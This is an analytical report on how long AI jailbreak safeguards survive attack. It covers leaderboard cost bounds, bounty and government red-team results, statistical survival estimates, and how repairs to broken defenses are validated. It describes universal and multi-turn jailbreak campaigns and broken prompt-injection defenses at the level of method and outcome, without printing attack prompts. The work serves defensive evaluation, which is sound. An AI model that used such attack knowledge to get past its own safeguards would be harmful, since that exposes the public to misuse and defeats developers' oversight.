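This imaginary attacker tries each attack on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. Attacks that pass get a longer test, for a total of 103 queries, and the search ends with the first universal attack. The estimate also rises if the known jailbreaks are near-copies, since ten versions of one idea are harder to find than ten separate ideas.

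When no attack succeeds, the last term in the formula has no finite estimate. Timm and colleagues therefore use a statistical shortcut known as the rule of three. If a share p of all possible attacks is universal, the chance that 1,000 random attacks include none of them is (1 − p)^1000. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest value of p that is still reasonably consistent with finding nothing:

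(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/1,000 = 0.3%

With 95% confidence, at most about one attack in 333 is universal, so an attacker choosing at random would have to test at least 333 on average to find one. Multiplying that number by the cost of each test gives a lower bound on the attacker's cost in dollars.

The bound of 0.3% is sound for random attacks of this kind, but in a space of 100 million combinations it allows up to 300,000 working jailbreaks. The bound also concerns the average cost. If one attack in 333 were universal, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding one within the first 100, so Timm and colleagues overstate their result when they write that an attacker "will have to spend" at least this much.

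The conversion to dollars is less convincing. The bound is $14,200 for every model, although queries to different models cost different amounts. It also stays the same if the attacker skips the eight-request check and sends 103 queries for every attack. For Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, that check made finding a jailbreak about 5 to 11 times cheaper. It should save even more on a model where nearly every attack fails the check, because the attacker would send eight queries for each failed attack instead of 103. Under the appendix's formula, this could lower the bound by a factor of almost 13, to about $1,100.

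The $14,200 figure therefore looks like a shared ceiling rather than a cost calculated for each model. FAR.AI's claim that the cost of breaking leading models varies more than a hundredfold depends on that figure, but its ranking of the models does not. Grok 4.5 remained the cheapest to break and Gemini 3.1 Pro the second cheapest under every setting the team tried.

All of these costs also assume that the attacker can keep sending harmful requests, but a real attacker might lose several accounts doing so.

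### What fixed attacks miss

FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because running them across so many requests would have cost too much, although Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models.

The exclusion matters most for the models with the best scores. UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in pre-launch versions of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, while FAR.AI found none in either model. "More than $14,200" is a lower bound for one search method. A better method could cost far less to run, as UK AISI's $330 attack on earlier Anthropic classifiers did.

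Cisco measured a similar gap by attacking 15 models first with single messages and then with conversations in which the attacker kept trying.

| Model | Success with one message | Success over a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |

GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.5 look about equally strong against single messages, but over a conversation, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded more than twice as often. A fixed test can therefore miss a large difference between models as well as make both look safer than they are. However, three Amazon models did better against conversations than against single messages, so no standard correction would turn a replay result into an estimate for adaptive attacks.

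### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published its test together with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under the standard, no known or easily discovered version of the listed attacks should reliably get a model to give usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Developers can meet the standard with methods that competitors already use and have described publicly, such as filtering inputs and outputs, screening the model's reasoning, and monitoring its internal activity.

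The standard is most useful for identifying weak defenses. A developer whose model fails can't argue that the problem is unsolved, because other companies have solved it. A pass means much less, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the result as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. That would be a reasonable first check, but the list of attacks would need to change regularly. Otherwise developers could train their models to resist those attacks, and the test would gradually come to measure only that.

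### Results for newer models

FAR.AI said it would add new models to the leaderboard as they came out. Its July results predate GPT-6, Gemini 4 and Fable 5.2, so the evidence on current models comes from other organizations, which use different attacks and scoring rules.

Gray Swan's private jailbreak benchmark covers 54 models. Single attempts against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol succeeded 2.3% of the time on chemical weapons and 3.3% on biological weapons, slightly more often than against GPT-6.2 Astra. Because these rates are per attempt, they can't show whether any one attack would pass FAR.AI's 75% threshold.

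Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026) introduced an index that combines four existing tests with a new one of common adversarial techniques, and also gives credit for answering harmless requests. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models without safety classifiers. This fairly represents what a determined attacker would face, since anyone running an open model can leave the classifiers out, but it also means that a gap between an open model and a closed one may come from the surrounding safeguards rather than better refusal training.

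Grok's ranking appears to have changed the most. F5 (2026) reported in August that Fable 5 had entered its security ranking at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, which agrees with FAR.AI. In F5 Labs' later table, *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 High is third at 93.31, behind Claude Sonnet 5 at 98.00 and Claude Haiku 5.5 at 94.61.

A rise that large would support FAR.AI's view that weak developers can catch up by adopting known defenses. But if "High" refers to the amount of reasoning the model does, that setting may account for some of the change. Cisco found that conversational attacks on an earlier model, Grok 4.1 Fast, succeeded almost 45 percentage points less often with reasoning turned on.

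## What the cases say together about survival time

Bounties, competitions, government tests and replay tests measure survival time differently, so no single figure covers them all. The cases suggest that survival depends on the attacker at least as much as on the defense. Some of the best-guarded models have lasted only hours against government experts, while successful bounty participants have typically needed tens of hours and whole crowds have needed thousands of hours combined.

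### The main cases compared

| Defense | Date | Attackers and access | What counted as a break | Time to break, or effort without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cygnet (circuit breakers) | July to August 2024 | Scale AI red-teamers, many messages | One harmful request | 16.5 minutes per success, on 70.4% of requests |
| Cygnet, possibly newer versions | September 2024 | Open competition, one message per attempt | One harmful request | No break reported in about a month |
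| Anthropic's prototype classifiers | Summer 2024 | 183 active participants, by invitation | Ten of ten questions | None in 3,000 hours over two months |
| Anthropic's demonstration | February 2025 | Public, with an automated grader | Eight of eight questions with one method | One in about 3,700 hours, within seven days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) as an agent | March to April 2025 | Almost 2,000 contestants | One target behavior | 68 attempts per break |
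| Two unnamed models | 2024 to 2025 | UK AISI experts | Universal, biology | 10 minutes for one, more than 7 hours for the other |
| Twelve research defenses | October 2025 | Specialists, adaptive attacks | Mostly one planted instruction | All broken, 3 to 21 months after publication where dates are known |
| Anthropic's input and output classifiers | Published January 2026 | Bounty participants | Eight of eight questions | Four in 695,000 queries, 27 hours each on average |
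| Anthropic's exchange classifier | Published January 2026 | Bounty participants | Eight of eight questions | One in 226,000 queries, after 100 hours |
| Anthropic's probe and classifier | Published January 2026 | Bounty participants | Eight of eight questions | None in 1,736 hours and 198,000 queries |
| Anthropic's deployed classifiers | February 2026 | UK AISI's automated attack | Universal, biology | 660,000 queries and $330, after months of development |
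| GPT-5.5, before launch | April 2026 | UK AISI experts | Every cyber request supplied | 6 hours |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | May 2026 | FAR.AI, with an old public jailbreak | Every request tested | 15 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Public bounty | Universal, cyber | None in 1,000 hours and 100,000 attempts |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Amazon researchers | Any help the safeguards should block | Two and a half days after launch, hours unknown |
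| GPT-5.6, before launch | June to July 2026 | UK AISI experts, grey-box access | Universal, cyber | Often within hours, in every round |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | FAR.AI, fixed attacks | 75% of requests in a field | $58 on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | FAR.AI, fixed attacks | 75% of requests in a field | None in 1,500 attacks on each, more than $14,200 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Four private organizations | Prohibited help, with the model still able to do the task | None, hours not published |

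These results can't be averaged together. It took 16.5 minutes to get an answer to one request from Cygnet, while the 100 hours for the exchange classifier covered answers to eight. For defenses that weren't broken, the length of the test gives only a minimum survival time, and some of those tests were much longer than others.

### Estimating survival from a test without a break

Suppose attackers find breaks at a constant rate of r per hour of work. The chance of getting through T hours without a break is then e^(−rT). Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with finding nothing:

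e^(−rT) = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/T

This is the rule of three that FAR.AI used in its cost estimates, applied to hours instead of attacks. If r is the break rate per hour, the average time to a break is 1/r, so when a defense goes T hours without a break, we can say with 95% confidence that its average is at least T/3 hours.

| Test | Hours without a universal jailbreak | Lowest average the test supports |
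|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's prototype, 2024 | 3,000 | 1,000 hours |
| Anthropic's probe and classifier, January 2026 | About 1,700 | About 570 hours |
| Claude Fable 5 bounty, June 2026 | 1,000 | About 330 hours |

A company that reports 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak has therefore shown about a third of the survival time that figure seems to imply. Even if the true average were 1,000 hours, at a constant rate half of all such defenses would break within about 690 hours, and a tenth within 105.

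The hours are also uncertain. Sharma and colleagues calibrated their estimate for the prototype using participants' own reports, and they warn that this may have made the estimate too high. Any overestimate of the hours raises the supported average by the same proportion.

A single break doesn't pin down the rate either. Attackers found one universal jailbreak in the 3,700 hours of Anthropic's demonstration, which suggests an average of 3,700 hours. But a defense weak enough to break 5.57 times on average in a test of that length would still have a 2.5% chance of breaking only once or not at all. A defense strong enough to break only 0.0253 times on average would have a 2.5% chance of breaking at least once. Dividing 3,700 by each of these numbers gives a 95% interval for the average:

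3,700 / 5.57 ≈ 660 hours, and 3,700 / 0.0253 ≈ 146,000 hours

The top of the interval is about 220 times the bottom. The interval overlaps with the prototype's result, since any average between 1,000 and 146,000 hours would fit both tests. So the hours alone aren't enough to conclude that the later classifiers were weaker, although their design gives good reason to think so.

The survival time also depends on how a break is defined. If all four people who passed every question are counted, instead of only the one with a universal method, the interval is about 360 to 3,400 hours.

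The true total may also have been somewhat higher than 3,700 hours. The Decoder quotes a February 9, 2025 post in which Anthropic's Jan Leike gives that figure for the effort before the first full pass, when nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic later gave the same figure for the whole test. The interval is so wide that the difference hardly matters.

### From attacker hours to calendar time

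How many days a defense lasts depends on how many people attack it. Anthropic's demonstration attracted about 530 attacker hours a day, while its prototype bounty attracted about 50.

| Attacker hours | At 530 hours a day | At 50 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 330 | 15 hours | 1 week |
| 570 | 1 day | 11 days |
| 1,000 | 2 days | 20 days |
| 3,700 | 1 week | 10 to 11 weeks |

The same defense could last two days during a heavily publicized challenge and nearly three weeks in an invitation-only bounty. In calendar time, the interval from the demonstration runs from a little over a day to nine months for the challenge, and from 13 days to eight years for the bounty.

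Both rates come from tests that offered prizes and didn't close participants' accounts. Nobody has published how many hours criminals spend attacking a deployed model, so the conversion doesn't predict when one of them will succeed. It mainly shows why a headline such as "broken in six days" should include an estimate of the effort involved.

### Why the break rate is not constant

The constant rate simplifies the arithmetic, but it treats every hour of attack as equally likely to succeed. Anthropic's demonstration is good evidence against this. Each of the four successful participants needed at least 33 hours, while the average participant spent about 11. Even if a fifth of all the hours came after someone's thirty-third, a constant rate would give only about a one in 600 chance (0.2⁴) that all four full passes came from those hours.

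Breaking a defense apparently required a long run of work by the same person or team. One skilled person who works for 50 hours may succeed where a hundred people who each give up after ten hours find nothing. Under both the constant-rate formula and the usual headline, the hundred people's 1,000 hours would count as 20 times the effort.

Differences in skill have a similar effect. If an expert breaks a defense in six hours on average and a beginner takes 10,000, a crowd of beginners who spend a combined 1,000 hours on it has a 90% chance of finding nothing. If they find nothing, the developer applies the rule of three and reports an average survival of at least 330 hours. That bound is correct for beginners but about 55 times too long for the expert.

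Something like this may have happened with Claude Fable 5, where UK AISI made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief first round, while the public bounty found none in 1,000 hours. UK AISI's six hours on GPT-5.5 don't measure how much faster its experts would have been on Fable 5, because GPT-5.5 is a different company's model. A closer comparison is Anthropic's system of two classifiers in sequence, where outside experts found universal jailbreaks although the bounty had produced none at full detail.

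Survival time is counted anew for each release, but attackers also learn and carry their knowledge over to the next model. OpenAI writes that its regular red-teamers build up their techniques over many launches.

When attackers share what they find, the rate of breaks rises even more abruptly. A team of two found the first universal jailbreak in Anthropic's demonstration. Once someone publishes a working method, the next attacker may need only minutes, as the old jailbreak for DeepSeek showed. An average of 1,000 hours describes only the search for the first break.

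### A survival curve for eight defenses

A survival curve plots the share of defenses still unbroken after each amount of effort, without assuming that they break at any particular rate. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of how readily AI agents assist with illicit tasks, applies the same idea to one model at a time. It defines survival at s as the probability that none of the first s attack strategies tried succeeds.

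The April 2026 study *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* includes enough detail to draw a survival curve. The defenses it covers protected secrets in a system prompt, so the numbers don't apply to jailbreaks. But the researchers kept attacking each defense until it broke or they reached a fixed limit, which few jailbreak tests do.

An AI attacker made ten attempts per round and used the results to improve the next ten. Each answer received a score from 0 to 1 for how much it leaked. A defense counted as broken once an answer scored 0.9 or more. If none did, testing stopped after 500 rounds, or 5,000 attempts.

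The study describes nine setups, one of which had no defense and broke almost at once. Five of the other eight also broke. The study's summary of this test lists only two survivors, an output filter and a combination of all the defenses. A third setup, the same combination without the output filter, also went through 5,000 attempts. It leaked in 23 of them but never scored above 0.10, so it also survived by the 0.9 rule.

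| Round | What happened | Defenses still unbroken | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Testing began | 8 | 100% |
| 39 | Screening of user messages broke | 7 | 87.5% |
| 49 | Security rules in the prompt broke | 6 | 75% |
| 84 | Marking off the user's text broke | 5 | 62.5% |
| 247 | Ranking instructions by priority broke | 4 | 50% |
| 277 | Repeating the rules before and after broke | 3 | 37.5% |
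| 500 | Testing stopped | 3 | 37.5% |

Median survival is 247 rounds, or roughly 2,470 attempts, whether the curve includes seven, eight or nine setups. The share of setups that survive to the end depends more on which ones are included. It is 29% if the third survivor is left out and 33% if the undefended setup is included.

All three survivors here reached the same limit, so survival at each step is the number of unbroken defenses divided by eight. When tests end at different times, the Kaplan–Meier method is needed. At each break, it multiplies the survival so far by the share of defenses still under test that did not break. Suppose testing of one survivor had stopped at round 100. That defense would have counted only until then, leaving four under test at round 247. When one of those four broke, survival would have fallen from 62.5% to three-quarters of that, or about 47%.

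The curve shows a second problem with assuming a constant rate, which is that the break rate fell over time. Across all the defenses combined, there was one break per 200 rounds up to round 84, then one per 470 up to round 277, and none in the last 669 rounds. The rate fell because the weak defenses broke first and left the strong ones, not because the defenses got stronger with age.

Within each of the five broken defenses, the risk of a break seems instead to have risen over time. Scores stayed near zero for many rounds, then jumped to 0.9 or higher in a single round. After 25 rounds, all five had leaked something, but none had reached the 0.9 score that counts as a break. The researchers warn that tests shorter than 50 to 100 rounds can badly overstate a defense's strength. Their results suggest a longer minimum, since two of the five would have passed a 100-round test.

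The output filter's record of zero leaks is weaker evidence than it looks, because the filter and the scoring both check answers for text from the system prompt. The researchers acknowledge that both miss disguised leaks, so a secret could have leaked without being counted. They also report zero leaks in 15,000 attempts across six runs of 5,000. Six runs of that size would total 30,000, so 15,000 may be the number for each of the two setups with a filter. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and they recommend the company's tools in the study.

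### What gets reported and what stays hidden

Published cases are biased in both directions. One bias is that breaks get reported more often than survival, which makes defenses look more fragile than they are, especially against narrow jailbreaks.

Private breaks have the opposite effect. A criminal with a working jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret, and a paid tester may have signed a confidentiality agreement. The public may also learn of a break long after the developer does. Anthropic did not publish details of four universal jailbreaks until January 2026, although participants had probably found them before Claude Opus 4 launched in May 2025.

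Developers can search their records for misuse, as Anthropic did after Pliny's claim about Fable 5, but they will find only the misuse that reviewers recognize. A jailbreak that disguises requests well enough to get past the classifiers might also get past a review that relies on similar tools.

The UK AI Security Institute's record is less affected by the bias toward successes. The institute reported in 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, so no failed attempts are missing from that tally. However, it has published times for only a few of those systems, chosen to illustrate contrasts, so these times are not a typical sample.

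For universal jailbreaks of the best-guarded models, the hidden breaks probably matter more than the bias toward publicity. Skilled testers with time and good access have kept finding these jailbreaks, often in systems that had survived a bounty. For one-off jailbreaks on lightly guarded topics, the bias toward publicity is probably larger, because many people try and only the successes get attention.

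### How one model can pass and fail in the same month

GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's attacks soon after UK AISI had broken it, probably because the testers had different access and methods and OpenAI had made repairs in between. Claude Opus 4.8 also withstood FAR.AI's attacks, although Hall counted 91 known jailbreaks that still worked on it. Those conflicting results probably had more to do with how success was defined.

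Survival also depends on the number of attempts. In one test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counted the model as successful only if it avoided giving unsafe help in all n attempts, and reported how the success rate changed as n grew. This is a survival curve measured in attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance p of working, the model's chance of surviving n attempts is (1 − p)^n.

In Gray Swan's benchmark, single attempts to get help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 1.4% of the time. If every attempt had that same chance of success, the model would withstand all 100 attempts by a tester only 24% of the time. In practice, successes probably cluster on certain requests and attacks, so the model would fail quickly against some and hold out much longer against others.

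The attacker's ability can be hard to separate from the defense's strength. In the April 2026 study, models with no added defense also attacked copies of themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all three secrets within 10 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reveal all three in one answer, longer than any of the five broken defenses lasted on Gemini. Claude may have been better at protecting the secrets, worse at attacking, or both. Running the same attacker against all three models would have shown which.

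### Have later defenses lasted longer?

For biological requests, the best defenses lasted longer in 2025 than in 2024. The time UK AISI took to break them rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. Although UK AISI reused a known attack in the first case, its need to invent a new one in the second is a sign of progress. The gain did not extend to topics that developers guarded less heavily.

Anthropic's later systems probably last longer than its first deployed ones, but the evidence for a large gain is thin. Testers of the newer probe and classifier system sent about 114 queries an hour. At that pace, the 695,000 queries against the older input and output classifiers would represent about 6,100 hours, or one universal jailbreak per 1,500 hours. The newer system went 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak, which is only enough to support an average of at least about 580 hours per jailbreak,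 so by this measure it could be weaker than the older one.

Comparing queries directly leads to a similar conclusion. At the older system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average, and the chance of finding none would be about one in three. High-risk vulnerabilities are a little more informative because they are more common. At the older rate, participants would have found 3.7 on average, but they found one. The chance of finding one or fewer at that rate is about 12%, or lower given the later participants' better prizes and guidance.

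Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the newest system had the longest minimum time to a high-risk vulnerability, at 30 hours. But participants found only one such vulnerability in that system, compared with 13 in the oldest. The fastest of 13 searches will usually take less time than a single search, even if the defenses are equally strong. The average times rose and then fell. Universal jailbreaks took an average of 27 hours in the oldest system and 100 hours in the exchange classifier, while high-risk vulnerabilities in the two classifiers that followed took an average of 33 hours.

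Timed results for OpenAI's cyber safeguards end with GPT-5.6 and show no clear increase from the six hours UK AISI needed to break GPT-5.5's. GPT-6 Astra's safeguards probably take longer to break, but without knowing how many hours its private testers spent, we can't calculate even a rule-of-three bound from their result.

Companies still differ widely in how well their models resist jailbreaks. FAR.AI's fixed attacks broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cheaply but failed against the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Open-weight models have improved the least.

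The time to a first narrow jailbreak has not clearly increased. Researchers reported one for o3-mini within a week of its release in early 2025, for GPT-5 within a day that August, and for Fable 5 within two and a half days in June 2026. These times mostly reflect how quickly people start testing. But old jailbreaks seem to be becoming less effective, judging by Hall's falling counts for successive Claude models.

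Stronger attackers may also be hiding some of the defenders' progress. Davies said that whenever defenders improved over the previous two years, his team developed more sophisticated attacks, and he called the time his team needs "a pretty rough metric". A constant six hours could mean that defenses did not improve, or that both sides improved at the same pace. Running the 2024 attacks on a 2026 model would show how much the defense had improved against those attacks, and running the 2026 attacks on a 2024 model would show how much the attackers had improved.

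Frequent releases make long survival times hard to observe. OpenAI has been releasing a new or updated model about every 30 days. At the prototype bounty's pace of 50 attacker hours a day, a model would get about 1,500 attacker hours of testing before the next release. Even if nobody broke it, that would be enough evidence to support an average survival time of only 500 attacker hours.

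## When a robustness fix counts as validated

After someone breaks a safeguard, its developer usually makes a repair and announces that it has fixed the problem. That announcement can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence:

- The system now blocks the reported attack. The developer has to repeat that attack many times, as Anthropic did when its new classifier for Claude Fable 5 blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases.
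- The system also blocks variants of the attack. Someone has to write new versions and try those, as OpenAI did when it tested systematic variations of old cyber jailbreaks on GPT-6 Astra.
- New breaks have become rarer. Skilled attackers have to search for new methods and take longer on the repaired system than on the old one. Anthropic's bounties on four successive classifier systems come closest to this.

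A company that has only rerun the old attack can truthfully say it fixed the jailbreak, but many readers will think the model has become harder to jailbreak in general. Timm and colleagues do make that broader claim, calling the best safeguards they tested "much more robust than those of their earlier predecessors" after more than a year of work on layered defenses. They are probably right, but their test used fixed attacks, so it can't measure how much longer it would take to find a new jailbreak.

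### A sequence of tests

A developer that wants to support all three claims needs a series of tests.

| Test | What a good result supports |
|---|---|
| Replay of the reported attack | That attack no longer works |
| Variants that the developer kept out of training | The repair covers more than one version of the attack |
| Fresh attackers who adapt | New breaks take at least a certain amount of effort |
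| Independent re-test of the deployed configuration | Customers get the system that passed |
| False positives on ordinary requests | The repair doesn't work by blocking everything similar |
| Bounties that continue after release | The defense holds up as attackers learn |

To support a block rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence, the system has to block about 300 attempts in a row during the replay, because a system with a 99% block rate would do that only about 5% of the time (0.99^300). Blocking ten in a row supports a rate of only about 74% at the same confidence level. Anthropic did not say how many attempts its 99% figure came from.

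Variants of an attack are a fair test of a repair only if they differ from the examples the developer used to make it. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard sets about the same requirement, since it covers known attacks and easily discovered versions of them.

Adaptive attackers are a harder test. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), they got past both jailbreak defenses tested, Llama Guard 3 and SafeHarbor. Some of the attackers should be new to the system, since returning testers may reuse the methods they know. People who tested earlier versions should also take part, because they are the most likely to notice that a close variant of the original attack still works after a fix.

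The independent re-test has to cover the system that customers actually use. UK AISI could not check the final safeguards on GPT-5.5 because of a configuration problem, so that fix never passed an independent re-test. A model's name may not be enough to identify it, since OpenAI had two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol in use at once. If the tested copy can't be identical to the deployed one, Clymer and colleagues want its safeguards chosen so that any error makes the deployed system look weaker than it is.

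A check on false positives needs a large sample when refusals are rare. At the 0.05% rate Anthropic reported for its probe and classifier, 5,000 requests would produce only two or three refusals, and a repair that doubled the rate could easily go unnoticed. With 100,000 requests, a rise from about 50 refusals to about 100 would be clear. If the repair blocks too much, the developer will loosen it and have to repeat the attack tests on the looser version, so a rough check for false positives at the start can save a lot of work.

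Testing has to continue after release because more people attack the system then. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer whose red team keeps searching for weaknesses, including on social media and black markets. The developer also buys jailbreaks on black markets if their price falls to what an amateur attacker might pay.

### How stopping early misleads

OpenAI's best automated jailbreak of GPT-5.6 never succeeded after the repair. A developer relying on that test alone could have reported a complete fix, but UK AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks in every round. They may have attacked a different version of the model.

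A good result on variants can be misleading too. Suppose an attack worked half the time before a fix, and new variants of it work 3% of the time afterward. That is a 17-fold improvement, but an attacker who tries 50 variants still has a 78% chance that at least one will work (1 − 0.97^50), if the attempts are independent.

Tests with fresh attackers cover only the kind of jailbreak the attackers were looking for. Fable 5's bounty ended without a universal jailbreak, but the model was taken off the market three days after launch because of a dispute over a narrow one.

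### How many hours a claim needs

A developer can also use the rule of three from the previous section to plan a test. If no one breaks the defense in T hours of testing, the result supports an average survival of at least T/3 hours. To claim an average of at least M hours, the developer therefore needs about 3M hours of testing in which no one breaks the defense.

A test can continue after a single break, but it has to run longer. The chance of seeing at most one break when x are expected is e^(−x)(1 + x), which falls to 5% when x is about 4.74. A developer that allows one break therefore needs about 4.74M hours.

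| Average survival claimed | Hours needed with no break | Hours needed with one break | Calendar time with no break, at 50 attacker hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 300 | 470 | 6 days |
| 500 hours | 1,500 | 2,400 | 1 month |
| 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4,700 | 2 months |
| 5,000 hours | 15,000 | 24,000 | 10 months |

The developer has to choose the number of allowed breaks in advance. If it extends the test after each break until the numbers look good enough, it can no longer claim 95% confidence.

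The no-break test is also hard to pass. If the true average is twice the claimed one, the system has only a 22% chance of lasting 3M hours without a break. Even if the true average is ten times the claimed one, the chance is 74%. Allowing one break in 4.74M hours raises that to 92%, so the longer test is often the better choice. A break during the test may therefore mean only that the test was too short to show how good the repair is.

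To claim that breaks have become rarer, the developer also needs a survival time for the old system. Suppose the old system broke every 500 hours on average. The new one would need 1,500 hours without a break to show that it is no worse, and 3,000 to show that it lasts at least twice as long. Most published figures for old systems come from only one to four breaks, so the real requirement is usually higher.

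All of these numbers assume a constant break rate and attackers as skilled and persistent as the ones the developer is worried about.

### Why each update partly restarts the count

Updating a model or classifier makes some earlier evidence out of date. A new model needs a new activation probe, and the hours attackers spent on the old probe aren't evidence that the new one is robust. A retrained classifier may block the reported attack but miss another that the previous version caught. A new model with the same classifiers may be better at following the disguised requests that get past them.

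Some evidence from before a fix still applies afterward, since the rules, training data and account enforcement often stay the same, and the developer can rerun old attacks within hours. Suppose a system has withstood 1,500 hours of testing when its developer retrains one classifier. If half of those hours still count, the developer has 750 and needs another 750 to keep claiming an average of 500 hours. Counting half is a judgment, so the developer should also publish the result for the new version alone.

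In May 2025, Anthropic opened a new bounty for its updated classifiers before deploying them, instead of relying on the February demonstration. That was the right approach, but it becomes impractical when updates are frequent. The developer in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues retrains its models every 24 hours, so no version would last long enough to undergo 1,500 hours of attacks. They propose testing the patching process as a separate safeguard, so that the evidence covers both how strong a single version is and how well the developer responds to new jailbreaks.

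### What a fix has to achieve

Some critics treat any later break as proof that a fix failed, and David Sacks came close to this position in the dispute over Fable 5. This standard is easy to check, leaves the developer little room for excuses, and makes sense where a single answer could do great harm. But UK AISI has broken every system it has tested, so all of them would fail this standard, whether the break took ten minutes of work or a hundred hours.

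Developers usually argue that full robustness is unattainable. Anthropic calls it "probably impossible" and says it wants to find and fix major jailbreaks before malicious users discover them. OpenAI says that no single safeguard is enough against a determined attacker, so it uses layers of safeguards and keeps testing. On this view, a fix succeeds if it makes jailbreaks harder to find and less severe. Anthropic's severity scale is partly a way to measure whether they have become less severe.

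The record supports the developers' view of what defenses can achieve, but companies can describe almost any outcome as making jailbreaks harder and less severe. Companies should therefore state in advance how many hours of attack a defense must withstand and how severe a break they will tolerate. They also shouldn't count on jailbreaks making the model less capable, since Zhu and colleagues found that the strongest models lose little capability.

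Clymer and colleagues show how a developer could make this position testable. The developer first estimates how many amateurs would try to cause large-scale harm without the model, how long they would be willing to spend and how likely they would be to succeed. It then repeats the estimate for amateurs using a model with no safeguards, which would save them time. Finally, it adds the hours its red team needed to get past the safeguards and the time lost to account bans.

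Suppose a harmful project takes 300 hours with an unprotected model, and a thousand people would spend that long on it but only a hundred would spend 400 hours. Safeguards that add 100 hours would then reduce the number of people who complete the project by 90%, even though all thousand could eventually find a jailbreak.

The developer may release the model only if the estimated risk stays below a fixed threshold, and it must forecast that risk a month ahead to allow time to respond. The method's weak point is its estimate of how long people would keep trying, which comes from expert surveys. But it at least produces a number that others can challenge.

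### Fast repair in place of long survival

Peng, Michael and colleagues argued in *Rapid Response* (November 2024) that if every defense eventually breaks, a developer might do better to concentrate on repairing breaks quickly. They tested six jailbreak methods on three models, each with a classifier that screened the user's messages. For each method, a language model wrote up to 1,000 similar attacks from one successful example, and the team used them to retrain the classifier.

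The retrained classifier cut the success rate of the same methods by a factor of more than 240, and that of unseen variants by a factor of more than 15. Much of the reduction came from the extra examples, since the average success rate was about 12% without them and 1.3% with the full number. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

These results are good evidence that a repair can cover variants of a reported attack. They are weaker evidence about whether new breaks become rarer, because the team chose the variants in advance and nobody attacked the retrained classifier. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the repair works might design attacks to evade it.

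*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports repair times for a classifier sold by the Chinese company Sangfor. Once staff confirm a new threat, AI agents write and check about 4,000 training examples, then retrain the classifier. Half of the examples are harmless, which helps limit false positives. A repair takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. The previous manual process took 40 to 90 hours. Over two months, the agents handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over.

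Several of the researchers work for Sangfor. Some of the threats, such as requests for help with gambling, were milder than weapons requests. The repair starts only after staff have confirmed the problem and collected at least 30 examples, so the full delay is longer than the repair time.

How far fast repair can replace long survival depends on the share of time that a working jailbreak is available:

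share of time exposed = repair time / (survival time + repair time)

The table applies this to three invented systems. The third breaks as quickly as the first but is repaired much faster.

| Survival | Repair | Share of time exposed | Breaks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 15 days | 75% | 18 |
| 60 days | 3 days | 4.8% | 6 |
| 5 days | 6 hours | 4.8% | 70 |

A defense that lasts five days can therefore match one that lasts 60 if its developer repairs it within six hours. Anthropic's 2025 target allows a public universal jailbreak on at most one day in every five to ten, an exposure of 10% to 20%. To meet that target with a defense that survives five days, a developer would have to repair it within about 13 to 30 hours, so Sangfor's repair times would fall within the range.

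### What the exposure figure leaves out

The calculation assumes that the developer learns of each break immediately. If detection takes 30 days, exposure rises from 4.8% to 35% for the system that lasts 60 days, and to 86% for the one with six-hour repairs. Fast repair therefore limits exposure only if the developer also detects breaks quickly. The developer may never detect a jailbreak that an attacker keeps private and uses sparingly.

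It also counts all exposed time as equally harmful. The two systems with 4.8% exposure are very different if an attacker needs only one opening, because one system has six openings a year and the other has 70. An attacker who already knows what to ask could collect the answers in an afternoon and would still have them after the flaw was fixed.

Peng and colleagues accept this limit. They think fast repair suits cases where each failure does little harm or where an attacker needs the jailbroken model for a long time, but that it may not be enough where one answer can do serious damage. If a defense is meant to block help with weapons, its developer should therefore also have to show that it survives for a long time. For most other misuse, a fast and well-documented repair process may be enough.

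Finally, the formula assumes that a repaired system lasts as long as it did before. If close variants of the old attack still work, the next break will come sooner.

### How outsiders report a bypass

Developers can fix a jailbreak quickly only if the people who find it can report it. In September 2025, UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre published advice on reporting programs. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they advised developers to define success clearly, ensure that staff can easily reproduce reports, and fix known weaknesses before opening a program. They also warned that a program does not automatically make a model safer.

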